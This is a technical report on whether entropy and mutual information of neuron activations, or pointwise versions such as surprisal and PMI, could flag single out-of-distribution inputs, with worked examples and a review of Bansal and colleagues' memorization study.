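# Entropy and mutual information of neuron activations as signals that a single input is out of distribution

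## What it means to detect an out-of-distribution input

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether a single input to a trained machine-learning model comes from the same distribution as the model's training data. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it does and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it doesn't. Detection is needed because most classifiers assign one of their known classes to any input they receive. For example, a network that classifies photographs of animals will label a street sign as an animal.

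*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) established the usual form of the task and the metrics used to evaluate it. Researchers have since looked for signs that an input is OOD in a network's outputs and in its internal features. This report focuses on the behaviour of individual neurons, which entropy and mutual information can summarise over a whole dataset. Entropy measures roughly how varied each neuron's responses are, and mutual information measures roughly how well one neuron's response predicts another's. The question is whether some version of these quantities, computed for a single input, could reveal that the input is OOD.

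### Neurons, layers and misplaced confidence

A neuron in an artificial network is a small piece of arithmetic. It multiplies each of its incoming numbers by a weight, adds up the products and an offset, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice of function, the ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves the rest alone. The number that comes out for a given input is the neuron's activation. Neurons sit side by side in layers, and each layer feeds the next. If gₖ(x) is the list of activations in layer k for input x, then

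gₖ(x) = max(0, Wₖ gₖ₋₁(x) + bₖ),

where Wₖ holds the weights, bₖ holds the offsets, and g₀(x) is the input itself, such as the pixel values of a photograph. Training adjusts the weights and offsets until the network's answers mostly match the labels.

A classifier's penultimate layer is its last layer of features. A final linear step turns that layer's activations into one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking their exponentials and dividing each by their sum. Suppose a classifier knows only dogs, cats and horses, and a street sign produces the logits 6, 3 and 1. The exponentials are about 403, 20 and 2.7, so the output is "dog" with 95% probability. The three probabilities must sum to one, so the classifier can't assign any probability to "none of these", and the exponential turns a modest lead into near-certainty. Hendrycks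 and Gimpel attributed much of this overconfidence to the exponential. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence in its top class was 91%.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that scaling up almost any input far enough brings a ReLU network's confidence arbitrarily close to 100%. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region its logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant. As an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, it eventually enters one region and never leaves. From there on, the gaps between the top logit and the others grow linearly with α, so the softmax probability of the top class tends to 1. The proof assumes that no two classes have identical weights in that region,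 which is a mild condition. Pixel values have an upper limit, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, but the effect still appears in practice. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, scaling random noise by a factor of only about 8 was typically enough to reach 99.9% confidence, though most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images.

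Real images produce a milder version of the problem. Tang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, measured an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier that averaged 98% confidence on its own test images and 84% on photographs of house numbers. An ordinary classifier for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, averaged 80% on its own test images and between 36% and 48% on five outside collections. Confidence therefore tends to drop on OOD inputs, which a detector can use, but 84% is still high enough to look reassuring on its own.

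### Scores and thresholds

A detector reduces each input to a single number, its score, and compares the score with a threshold. With the convention that higher means more ID-like, the rule for a score S and threshold γ is:

- if S(x) ≥ γ, treat x as ID and keep the classifier's answer;
- if S(x) < γ, treat x as OOD and reject it.

Some authors give high scores to OOD inputs instead, and a change of sign converts one convention into the other.

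A sample of the OOD inputs a detector will face is rarely available in advance, so the threshold usually has to be set from ID data. *EOOD* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical choice, the value that accepts 95% of ID inputs. *Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024) puts the same procedure in statistical terms. The null hypothesis is that the input came from the training distribution, and the p-value is the share of ID inputs that score as low as this input or lower. The threshold sets the false-alarm rate at 5% but doesn't guarantee how many OOD inputs the detector will catch.

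Many detectors are post-hoc, meaning they work on a trained network without retraining it. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) explains that this is useful in production systems, where retraining can be prohibitively expensive. A score that needs only a record of the network's activations would also be post-hoc.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition of OOD in earlier work and supplied one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large benchmark of detectors. It requires, in effect, that nearly all of the OOD distribution's probability lie where the training distribution has almost none, as with pictures of cars compared with a dataset of animals. In everyday usage, OOD means only "from some other distribution", which allows the two distributions to overlap. When they do, the same photograph could have come from either one, and no score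 can determine which.

### What has shifted, and how far

Suppose the classifier of dogs, cats and horses receives three new images: a photograph of a donkey, a pencil sketch of a dog, and a photograph of a street sign.

The donkey is a case of semantic shift, a change in which classes or topics occur, so none of the three available answers is right. The sketch is a case of covariate shift, a change in style, source or background while the classes stay the same, so one of the answers is still right. Yang and colleagues distinguish the two using the joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y. Covariate shift changes only P(X), whereas semantic shift changes P(Y) and, as a result, P(X). Both shifts can occur together, as in a sketch of a donkey, so *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as separate axes.

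Whether a detector should reject the sketch depends on the application. Zhang and colleagues count images with covariate shift as ID, because a classifier should still recognise a blurry dog as a dog. Yang and colleagues point to medical image classification as a case where the model should be very conservative and answer only for inputs exactly like its training data. A claim that a score "detects OOD inputs" therefore means little unless we know which kind of shift it refers to. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reported that leading detectors, although meant to detect semantic shift, relied mostly on covariate shift and could easily reject familiar classes in an unfamiliar style.

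An OOD input's distance from the training data is separate from its kind. The donkey is near-OOD because it closely resembles the training data, and the street sign is far-OOD because it does not. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues use other datasets of everyday objects as near-OOD, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far-OOD.

The boundary between near and far is not fixed. ImageNet's classes are too diverse for out-of-distribution datasets to be sorted by meaning, so the same benchmark sorts them by how hard they are for existing detectors to identify. It puts iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs, in the far group, while the survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) lists it as near. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares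 and Brockmeier, 2026) measured the distances with a separate image model and found that images of house numbers fall in a middle group relative to CIFAR-10 and in the far group relative to Tiny ImageNet. Near and far describe a pair of datasets, so a result on "far-OOD" inputs from one benchmark may not hold on another.

### Measuring a detector

Comparisons of detectors mostly use two metrics. To see how both work, suppose five ID images score 9, 8, 7, 6 and 3, and five OOD images score 5, 4, 2, 1 and 0.

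AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random ID input gets a more ID-like score than a random OOD input, so guessing gives 50%. Five ID images and five OOD images make 25 pairs. The ID images at 9, 8, 7 and 6 score higher than all five OOD images, which accounts for 20 pairs, and the ID image at 3 scores higher than three of them. The AUROC is therefore 23/25, or 92%.

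FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. With only five ID images, accepting at least 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold drops to 3. The OOD images with scores of 5 and 4 are then accepted too, and FPR95 is 2/5, or 40%. It is useful to check both metrics because a single low-scoring ID image has greatly worsened FPR95 here while barely lowering the AUROC.

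Published FPR95 figures may not be comparable, because papers differ on which group counts as "positive". Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. On the ten scores above, catching all five OOD images means wrongly rejecting one of the five ID images, so the same detector would have an FPR95 of 20%. AUROC is the same under either convention.

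Neither figure reflects how rare OOD inputs are in practice. Suppose one upload in a thousand is OOD, the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, and FPR95 is 40% in the first sense. Out of 100,000 uploads, the detector flags 60 of the 100 OOD images and 4,995 ID images.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how unpredictable a quantity is. For a variable A that takes the value a with probability p(a),

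H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a),

and the unit is the bit. To apply this to a neuron, sort its activations into bins. Two will do: "off" for an activation of zero and "on" for anything above. A neuron that is on for half of the photographs in a dataset has an entropy of 1 bit, the most that two bins allow. If it is on for a quarter of them, the entropy is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.415, or about 0.81 bits. A neuron that is always on has an entropy of zero. The choice of bins affects the answer, and finer bins generally give a higher figure. When the number is an activation entropy, the probabilities are simply the frequencies of the neuron's activations over a set of inputs.

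Mutual information (MI) measures how much two variables tell about each other:

I(A;B) = Σ p(a,b) log₂ [ p(a,b) / (p(a) p(b)) ].

The ratio compares how often two values occur together with how often they would if the variables were independent. Take two neurons, A and B, each on for half of the photographs, with these joint frequencies:

| | B on | B off |
|---|---|---|
| A on | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| A off | 0.1 | 0.4 |

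If the two neurons were independent, each cell would be 0.25. The two cells where the neurons agree together contribute 0.8 × log₂(0.4/0.25), about 0.54 bits, and the two where they disagree contribute 0.2 × log₂(0.1/0.25), about −0.26 bits. The mutual information is therefore about 0.28 bits. It would be 1 bit if the neurons always agreed and zero if they were independent.

Entropy and MI are both averages over a distribution, so neither has a value for a single input until someone defines one. The figure of 0.28 bits describes the pair of neurons over that whole set of photographs, not any one photograph. A street sign gives neuron A one activation, say "on", and a single activation has no entropy. If we treated the sign as a dataset of one, its activation would have probability 1, and every entropy and MI would be zero, as they would be for a dog. The obvious candidates for a single-input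 value are the terms inside the two sums, surprisal and pointwise mutual information, though there are others.

### Why a dataset-level figure comes too late

An average over many inputs barely changes when one more arrives. Suppose an operator tracks neuron A's entropy over the last 1,000 uploads, 500 of which switched it on. If the next upload is a street sign that also switches it on, the entropy changes by at most about three millionths of a bit, and the user has already received the answer "dog".

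*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared methods for testing whether a batch of deployment inputs, between 10 and 10,000 of them in its experiments, matches the training distribution. Such a test can detect that a camera has grown slightly dim, even when each photograph looks plausible by itself. Dadalto and colleagues also consider single-input detection poorly suited to finding shifts of this sort. But *Failing Loudly* states explicitly that its framework cannot decide whether any given sample is ID or OOD. *CADet* (2022) used batches of only 3 to 20 images, but its test needs every image in a batch to come from the same distribution. *CADet* describes this requirement as impractical for real applications, where live traffic mixes ID and OOD inputs.

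When each output triggers an action, the input has to be checked before the action, so a monthly statistic on input quality would come too late. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, study networks that find the runway in camera images as an aircraft lands, with monitors that can reject individual images. Following earlier work, they caution that an input being OOD is at best a rough proxy for the network being wrong, since a network may handle some OOD inputs correctly and fail on some in-distribution ones. Even a perfect OOD detector would therefore reject some images in which the network had found the runway correctly and accept some in which it had not.

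## Activation entropy and mutual information over a dataset, and the proposal to apply them to single inputs

The suggestion that entropy and mutual information could flag a single OOD input comes from one sentence near the end of *Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns* (Bansal, Pruthi and Belinkov, 2022), which offers it as an idea for later work. The paper looks for a way to tell whether a whole network has memorized its training data instead of learning something more general, and all its experiments compare networks with one another.

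### Two kinds of memorization

Heuristic memorization means learning a shortcut that happens to correlate with the label. If nearly every horse in the training photographs stands in a green field, a classifier can score well by learning that green fields mean "horse". Example-level memorization means learning individual training examples by heart. A network has to do this to fit wrong labels. If a photograph of a cat is labeled "horse", no general pattern connects the two, so the network can only predict that label by remembering the photograph.

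The shortcut fails on a horse in a stable, and memorized answers don't help with photographs the network has never seen. To find a shortcut, someone normally has to suspect it and then collect labelled images on which it fails, such as horses indoors, so shortcuts that nobody suspects go untested.

Bansal and colleagues wanted to detect memorization using only ordinary, unlabelled inputs, and they guessed that it would show in how varied a network's activations are. They measured variety by the entropy of each neuron and the mutual information (MI) between pairs of neurons, where low MI means that the two neurons respond in different ways.

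Their toy example is a two-layer network that learns to separate two concentric circles of points. They trained it on the plain task, on a version with an extra feature whose sign reveals the label, and on a version with shuffled labels. With the extra feature, the neurons behaved much alike, with lower entropy than in the other two networks and high MI between many pairs. With shuffled labels, entropy was higher and most pairs had low MI.

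### How to compute the two measures

The procedure runs a trained network on S unlabelled inputs from a distribution similar to the training data and records the activation of each of the N neurons under study for each input.

To compute a neuron's entropy, researchers divide the range of its recorded activations into equal-width bins, usually 100, and apply the entropy formula to the share of inputs in each bin. With 100 bins and base-2 logarithms, the maximum is about 6.6 bits. Because the bins span each neuron's own range, multiplying all its activations by ten leaves the entropy unchanged. But a single extreme activation can stretch the range so far that the rest fall into a few bins, which lowers the entropy.

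Binning works less well for pairs of neurons. A grid of 100 by 100 bins has 10,000 cells, and a few thousand inputs would leave most of them empty. For MI, Bansal and colleagues therefore used the estimator that Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger introduced in *Estimating Mutual Information*. This estimator uses distances between neighbouring points, so its resolution is finer where the data are denser.

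For neurons A and B, treat each input i as a point in the plane, with its activation of A as one coordinate and its activation of B as the other. Then:

1. Find the distance εᵢ from point i to its k-th nearest neighbour, where k is a small whole number. The distance between two points is the larger of their differences on A and on B.
2. Count the other inputs whose activation of A differs from that of input i by less than εᵢ. Call this number n_A(i), and find n_B(i) in the same way.
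3. Average over all S inputs:

I(A;B) ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(S) − (1/S) Σᵢ [ψ(n_A(i) + 1) + ψ(n_B(i) + 1)].

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers, so the result is in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Bansal and colleagues omit the two "+ 1" terms, which gives the same result if each count includes input i itself.

Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and k is 3, so that ψ(k) is about 0.92 and ψ(S) about 6.91. If the neurons are independent, most inputs that are close to input i on A are far from it on B. Its third-nearest neighbour in the plane is therefore far away, and typically about 50 other inputs lie within that distance on each neuron alone. Since ψ(51) is about 3.92, the input contributes 0.92 + 6.91 − 3.92 − 3.92, or roughly zero. If B always equals A, the same inputs are close on both neurons, so only two others are nearer than the third neighbour,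 and the contribution is 0.92 + 6.91 − 0.92 − 0.92, about 6 nats. The estimator averages these contributions, so it also gives a value for each input.

Kraskov and colleagues found in simulations that their estimate of mutual information averages zero for independent variables under every distribution they tried, though they had no proof. Researchers still use the method to track how models learn. *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification* (2025) applies it to grokking, a model's sudden improvement on new data long after it has fitted its training data.

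Repeating the calculation for every pair of neurons gives an N × N table. A layer of 768 neurons has about 295,000 distinct pairs, so Bansal and colleagues ruled out newer estimators that train a separate small network for each pair. They acknowledge that using pairs is a simplification and that, in principle, one would measure the information shared among whole sets of neurons.

### Shortcuts lower entropy and raise mutual information

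In two of the experiments, Bansal and colleagues planted a shortcut and varied its strength. One used Colored MNIST, a version of the standard MNIST set of handwritten digits in which 0 to 4 form one class, 5 to 9 form the other, and every image is green or red. They varied the share of training images in which low digits were green and high digits were red, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and trained a small three-layer network on each version. As the share rose, accuracy fell on validation images whose colour was unrelated to their class, so the networks were relying on colour. Entropy also fell, most sharply when the shortcut held for every training image, and more pairs of neurons had high MI.

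Bansal and colleagues repeated the experiment with Sentiment Adjectives, a set of about 6,000 film reviews from IMDb. Each review contained adjectives from a positive list ("good", "great") or a negative one ("bad", "awful"), but never both. In 67% of the reviews, the adjective already matched the true sentiment. They changed the labels of a growing share of the rest until the adjective always predicted the label, and fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, on each version. Entropy again fell and MI rose, but entropy changed only in the later layers. They suggest that fine-tuning stores the shortcut there. If so, the choice of layer matters when monitoring these quantities.

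Natural shortcuts are less clean than planted ones. To study one, Bansal and colleagues used Bias-in-Bios, a collection of about 400,000 biographies from which a model predicts occupations. Most of the professors are men, for example, so a model can use gender as a clue. The researchers compared versions of RoBERTa, a larger language model, trained on the original texts, on texts with gendered words such as pronouns removed, and on sets rebalanced by gender. To measure how much each model encoded gender, they trained a second classifier to predict gender from the model's activations.

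The model trained on the original texts had the lowest entropy, as predicted. Among the models trained on scrubbed or rebalanced data, entropy showed no consistent trend. MI, by contrast, was higher in models that encoded more gender information, and it clearly separated the original texts from the scrubbed ones.

The other natural case was NICO++, a set of animal photographs in different settings. Bansal and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on an unbalanced set and on a balanced one. The unbalanced set showed each of six animals in its own setting, such as bears on grass and dogs in water, while the balanced set showed every animal in all of these settings. The network trained on the unbalanced set had lower entropy in all four of its blocks of layers, and more of its neuron pairs had high MI.

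### Memorized examples do the reverse

Bansal and colleagues induced example-level memorization by shuffling the labels of a growing share of the training examples in MNIST and IMDb, and measured activations on ordinary validation inputs. Accuracy fell. Entropy rose and MI fell, the opposite of the pattern for shortcuts.

In the MNIST network, entropy jumped when only a quarter of the labels were shuffled. As more were shuffled, it kept rising in the second and third layers but stayed flat in the first. DistilBERT's entropy barely changed until the share of shuffled labels was high. Bansal and colleagues speculate that pretraining had given DistilBERT enough useful structure to keep learning the task despite some wrong labels.

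*Reason to Rote* (2025) reports something similar in language models that learn arithmetic from partly wrong answers. Before a model memorizes the wrong answers, its neurons' activations form smooth patterns with clear boundaries. Afterwards the broad patterns remain but are noticeably noisier. Putting the earlier activations back into the later model sharply reduced its recall of the wrong answers and restored its validation accuracy to 100%, so the changed activations were causing the memorization. This is good evidence of a link between activations and memorized examples, although the experiment didn't measure entropy.

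Bansal and colleagues mention complexity as one possible explanation for why the two kinds of memorization have opposite effects. A network that stores many unrelated examples has to compute a far more complicated function than one that checks for the colour red. To test this explanation, they compared entropy and MI with three standard measures of a network's complexity, all based on the size of its weights. With shuffled MNIST labels, the correlations were between 0.94 and 1.00 in absolute value, so activation diversity may be little more than a proxy for complexity there. On Colored MNIST, they were between 0.14 and 0.58, which suggests that entropy and MI reflect something else about shortcuts.

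Entropy and MI require no labels here, unlike more direct measures of memorization. For example, *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) uses the mutual information between a network's predictions and the noisy training labels, given the true labels. This tracks the memorized labels themselves, but it requires both the noisy and the true label of every example.

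### Ranking networks

Bansal and colleagues also tried using entropy and MI for model selection. They ranked the networks for each task by mean entropy and by mean MI, and compared each ranking with one from a conventional measure that needs labelled data. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every pair of networks is in the same order in both rankings, 0 if as many pairs disagree as agree, and −1 if all disagree.

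| Task | Conventional measure | τ for mean entropy | τ for mean MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Validation accuracy | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shuffled MNIST | Validation accuracy | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sentiment Adjectives | Validation accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Shuffled IMDb | Validation accuracy | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Bias-in-Bios | Ease of recovering gender | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Bias-in-Bios | Sufficiency gap | 0.20 | 0.33 |
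| Bias-in-Bios | True-positive-rate gap | 0.20 | 0.07 |

The true-positive-rate gap is the difference between men and women in how often the model recognises their occupation. The sufficiency gap is the difference in how reliable a predicted occupation is for each. A τ of 0.07 means only slightly more pairs agreed than disagreed.

The high values come from artificial tasks in which the networks were made to differ widely in one respect. On Bias-in-Bios, the only natural task in the table, agreement is weak. Bansal and colleagues point out that the conventional measures for this task also disagree among themselves, but that is only a partial defence. The 2-norm, a simple measure of weight size, reached 0.60 on the true-positive-rate gap and 0.87 on the sufficiency gap, well above both entropy and MI. However, it failed on other tasks, with a τ of 0.00 on Sentiment Adjectives and −0.20 on Colored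 MNIST, while entropy and MI had positive values on every task.

The two perfect scores also depend on knowing which kind of memorization to expect. More accurate networks have higher entropy on Colored MNIST but lower entropy on Shuffled MNIST. Someone who didn't know which kind of memorization affected a set of networks could not tell whether high or low entropy indicated the better ones.

Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are comparative, so a user has to know either that one of the networks generalises well, to serve as a reference, or what kind of memorization to expect. An entropy of, say, 3 bits can't be interpreted by itself, and values can't be compared across architectures. When they trained networks of one to four layers, the expected pattern appeared at every depth, but the entropies fell in different ranges. Values also vary widely between neurons in the same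 network, which could hide a moderate difference in memorization between two networks. They tested only small to moderately large networks, which left open how the measures behave in larger ones.

### From networks to single inputs

The proposal about OOD detection appears among the suggestions for future work. Bansal and colleagues name it as a "viable direction" and suggest using "point-wise versions" of entropy and MI to judge a single input. They don't define the point-wise versions or explain why OOD inputs should stand out. For the idea to work, something like the following has to be true:

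1. On ID inputs, networks that have memorized differ in entropy and MI from networks that have not.
2. Each input makes its own contribution to a network's entropy and MI.
3. Within one trained network, the contributions of OOD inputs differ from those of ID inputs, in a direction known beforehand.
4. The difference is large enough, relative to the variation among ID inputs, for a threshold to separate the two groups.

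The experiments support premise 1, though less firmly for natural shortcuts than for planted ones. Premise 2 follows from the definitions, since both measures are averages over inputs. The proposal also depends on premises 3 and 4, which none of the experiments test.

Bansal and colleagues gave the same kind of ordinary input to several networks to find out which network had memorized. This is a problem for using their measures in a detector, which has to pick out unusual inputs to a single network. If that network has low entropy because it relies on a shortcut, its entropy is equally low whether the next image shows a horse or a street sign.

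NICO++ comes closest to an exception. Its evaluation images show every animal in all the shared settings, so many of the combinations were new to the network trained on the unbalanced set. But both networks received the same images, and the comparison was between the networks, not between familiar and unfamiliar combinations within one network.

The link to memorization doesn't tell us whether an OOD input should raise or lower entropy and mutual information. Suppose a network trained on Colored MNIST has learned only colour, so that some neurons activate for red and others for green. A red letter "A" is a semantic shift, but the network responds only to the red, so it produces common activations in their usual pairings, as it would for any red digit. A blue "7" is a covariate shift, and it may partly activate both groups of neurons, producing rare activations in a combination that never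 occurred in training. A network that had learned the digits' shapes instead might produce unusual activations for the letter and nearly ordinary ones for the blue "7".

Analogy doesn't settle the direction either. Unfamiliar inputs might make a network fall back on its shortcuts, which should produce something like the low-entropy, high-MI pattern. They might instead scatter its activations, as shuffled labels do, which should produce something closer to high entropy and low MI. Everything Bansal and colleagues observed is compatible with both possibilities.

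There is also evidence from fixed networks that unusual activations can indicate that an input came from the training data. *Finding NeMo* (2024) looks for the neurons responsible for memorizing particular prompts in image generators. It subtracts each neuron's mean activation over non-memorized prompts from its activation for a memorized prompt, then divides by the standard deviation. It calls large results "out-of-distribution" activations, even though the prompts that produce them are memorized from the training data. A detector that treated every such outlier as a sign of an OOD input would therefore reject some memorized prompts.

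Premise 4 has a separate problem, which is that Bansal and colleagues don't report how much the contributions of individual ID inputs vary. The spread they report is across neurons, or pairs of neurons, and each value is already averaged over thousands of inputs. Without knowing how much individual inputs vary, we can't tell whether even a reliable average difference between ID and OOD inputs is large enough to help classify a single input.

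A direct test would compute a point-wise entropy or MI score for ID and OOD inputs on one trained network and measure the AUROC separately for semantic and covariate shifts. Repeating this on the Colored MNIST networks would show whether the direction of the effect depends on how much the network relies on a shortcut. It is unclear whether anyone has run such a test as a follow-up to the 2022 paper. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024), a study of language models, cites the paper's two kinds of memorization but says it does not test the finding about high entropy.

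*Memorisation Cartography* (Dankers, Titov and Hupkes, 2023), which also cites the work, measures memorization per example in a different way. It scores five million pairs of sentences in machine translation. The score for an example is the probability that models give the correct translation when the example was in their training data, minus the probability when it was not. Computing it required training 40 models for each language pair, each on a random half of the data. Because the score requires the correct translation as well as the extra models, it could not serve as a post-hoc check on a new, unlabelled input.

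The closest work to the proposal came from separate research on software testing. *Neuron Activation Coverage* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) uses a single density for each neuron to score both individual inputs and whole networks, and does not cite Bansal and colleagues.

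## What entropy or mutual information can mean for one input

Entropy is the average of surprisal, and MI is the average of pointwise mutual information (PMI), so surprisal and PMI are the obvious versions for one input. Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann (2014) point out in *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* that even a single observation's value requires a valid probability distribution over all possible outcomes. A detector therefore needs probabilities estimated beforehand from the neurons' activations on ID inputs, such as the training data, but it can then score new inputs one at a time.

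### Surprisal

The surprisal of an activation a is minus the logarithm of its probability:

h(a) = −log p(a).

A neuron that is on for a quarter of the ID photographs has a surprisal of 2 bits when it is on and about 0.415 bits when it is off. The average of these two values, weighted by how often each occurs, is the neuron's entropy of 0.81 bits. The entropy of any variable is its average surprisal, H(A) = Σ p(a) h(a).

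*JIDT* (2014), which describes a software toolkit for such measures, interprets surprisal as a code length. The code that records a neuron's activations in the fewest bits on average gives common values short codes and rare values long ones, and the surprisal of a value is the length of its code. The logarithm also makes surprisals add up across independent neurons. If two independent neurons are each on for a quarter of the photographs, each being on has a surprisal of 2 bits. Both are on for a sixteenth of the photographs, which has a surprisal of 4 bits.

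For continuous activations, surprisal is calculated from a probability density instead of a probability. A density can exceed 1, so surprisal can be negative, and its value depends on the scale used to measure the activation, as *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* notes for continuous entropy.

### Pointwise mutual information

PMI is the logarithm inside the formula for MI:

i(a;b) = log [ p(a,b) / (p(a) p(b)) ].

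For neurons A and B, which agree on 80% of the photographs, the PMI is about 0.68 bits when they agree and −1.32 bits when they disagree. The average of these two values, weighted by how often each occurs, is the pair's MI of 0.28 bits.

A negative PMI means that the two activation values occur together less often than independence would predict. Wibral and colleagues call such an observation "misinformative". Someone who knew only that A was on would have wrongly expected B to be on too.

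MI can't be negative, even though PMI can. If i is the PMI, each pair of activations contributes p(a,b) × p(a)p(b)/p(a,b) = p(a)p(b) to the average of 2⁻ⁱ over ID inputs, so that average is at most 1. The average of the logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average, so the average of −i is at most log₂ 1 = 0. MI is the average of i, so it is at least 0.

The same calculation limits how many ID inputs can have a very low PMI. Since 2⁻ⁱ, where i is the PMI in bits, averages at most 1 over ID inputs, at most a fraction 2⁻ᶜ of them can have a PMI of −c bits or lower. A threshold of −4.32 bits, or about −3 nats, therefore rejects at most 5% of ID inputs for any pair of neurons, provided the probabilities are correct. Surprisal has no such threshold that works for every neuron, because a surprisal of 4 bits may be typical of one neuron and very high for another.

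Average surprisal equals entropy, and average PMI equals MI, only when the average is taken over inputs from the reference distribution. Suppose a neuron is on for a quarter of ID photographs and for every photograph in an OOD set of street signs. Over the street signs alone, the neuron never varies, so its entropy is zero. But measured against the ID photographs, each sign has a surprisal of 2 bits, above the ID average of 0.81 bits. A set of OOD inputs can therefore have low entropy even when every input in it has high surprisal.

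A detector based on surprisal gives rare activations high scores by definition, which removes part of the uncertainty about direction. The opposite effects of shortcuts and wrong labels are on a network's entropy over ordinary inputs. OOD inputs may still not produce rare activations.

### Other ways to divide the average

PMI is one of many per-input quantities that average to MI, because adding any term that averages to zero over ID inputs leaves the average unchanged. *How to measure the information gained from one symbol* (DeWeese and Meister, 1999) studies this problem in neuroscience, where researchers want to know how much information a single neural response conveys.

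To see how much the choice can matter, take a neuron C that is on for 20% of photographs, and a neuron D that is on for half of those and for no others. D is therefore on for 10% of photographs overall. Suppose we know only C's activation and ask how much it tells us about D. There are two obvious measures:

- The surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, between D's probabilities once C is known and D's overall probabilities: Σ p(d|c) log₂ [p(d|c)/p(d)].
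- The specific information is the reduction in D's entropy: H(D) − H(D|c).

| | Surprise (bits) | Specific information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| C on | 0.74 | −0.53 |
| C off | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Average | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Learning that C is on raises D's chance of being on from 10% to 50%. This is a large change, so the surprise is high. It also makes D harder to predict, so the specific information is negative. Both measures average to the mutual information, but they rank C's two activations (on and off) in opposite orders.

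Bezzi's *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus* found the same reversal in a model of a brain cell that fires only when a rat is in one part of a track. That part was the most informative location when measured by surprise, but the least informative when measured by specific information if the cell's firing there was variable enough.

Bezzi reports that DeWeese and Meister proved that surprise is the only one of these decompositions that is never negative, and that specific information is the only additive one. Additive means that the information from C, plus the further information from another neuron once C is known, equals the information from both together. The first result can hold only among measures of a restricted form, since giving every activation the same 0.27 bits also avoids negative values. Any weighted average of surprise and specific information also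 averages to the MI, so there are infinitely many possible decompositions.

In *Decomposing stimulus-specific sensory neural information via diffusion models*, Laquitaine, Azeglio and colleagues (2025) proposed using axioms to narrow the choice of measure. They require a measure to average to the MI, to be additive and non-negative, and to be local, meaning that a change in how a neuron responds to one stimulus shouldn't affect the information assigned to a very different stimulus. They show that surprise, specific information and two other established measures are not local, because each depends on how often responses or stimuli occur overall.

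These axioms work for finding which stimuli a neuron is sensitive to, but not for detecting OOD inputs. An activation is rare only relative to the activations on all other inputs, so a detector has to depend on the whole distribution. Requiring non-negative values would also rule out PMI, whose negative values mark unusual combinations.

The ambiguity is less serious for two neurons than it might seem, because a detector can read both. Surprise and specific information treat D's activation as unknown and average over it. If C and D are both on, the PMI is log₂(0.1/0.02), or 2.32 bits. If C is on and D is off, it is −0.85 bits. The surprise of 0.74 bits is the mean of these two values, so it doesn't show whether D was on or off. Another advantage of PMI is that it combines surprisals, as h(a) + h(b) − h(a,b), which connects it directly to the probability of the activations.

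The choice does matter when one of the variables is unknown, such as the correct label of a new input. Surprise and specific information about the label then generally give different scores, but the scores are equal if all classes are equally common.

### From pairs of neurons to a whole layer

A layer has many more than two neurons, and mutual information has no unique extension to three or more variables, as Varley (2026), in *The many faces of multivariate information*, explains. Varley describes several options that measure different kinds of dependence. One of them, total correlation, is the sum of the neurons' separate entropies minus their joint entropy:

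T = Σ H(Aᵢ) − H(A₁, …, A_N).

It is zero if all the neurons are independent. If all N neurons are copies of one another, it reaches its maximum of (N − 1) times the entropy of one neuron.

For one input with activations a = (a₁, …, a_N), the corresponding value is the pointwise total correlation:

t(a) = log [ p(a₁, …, a_N) / (p(a₁) × … × p(a_N)) ].

For two neurons, this is the PMI. *TCGM* (2020), a method for learning from several types of data at once, defines it under this name. *JIDT* calls it local multi-information, and Van de Cruys (2011), in *Two Multivariate Generalizations of Pointwise Mutual Information*, calls it specific correlation.

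Averaging the PMI over all pairs of neurons, as a per-input version of Bansal and colleagues' table might do, is not equivalent to computing the pointwise total correlation. Suppose that A and B are independent, that each is on for half of the ID photographs, and that a third neuron, E, is on whenever exactly one of them is on and off otherwise. Any two of the three neurons are independent, so the PMI of every pair is always zero. But the three are never all on together in the ID photographs, so a street sign that switches them all on has a pointwise total correlation of minus infinity and an average PMI of zero.

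Adding up the MIs of pairs can also count the same dependence more than once. If three neurons are identical and each is on for half of the photographs, their total correlation is 2 bits, but the MIs of the three pairs add up to 3 bits.

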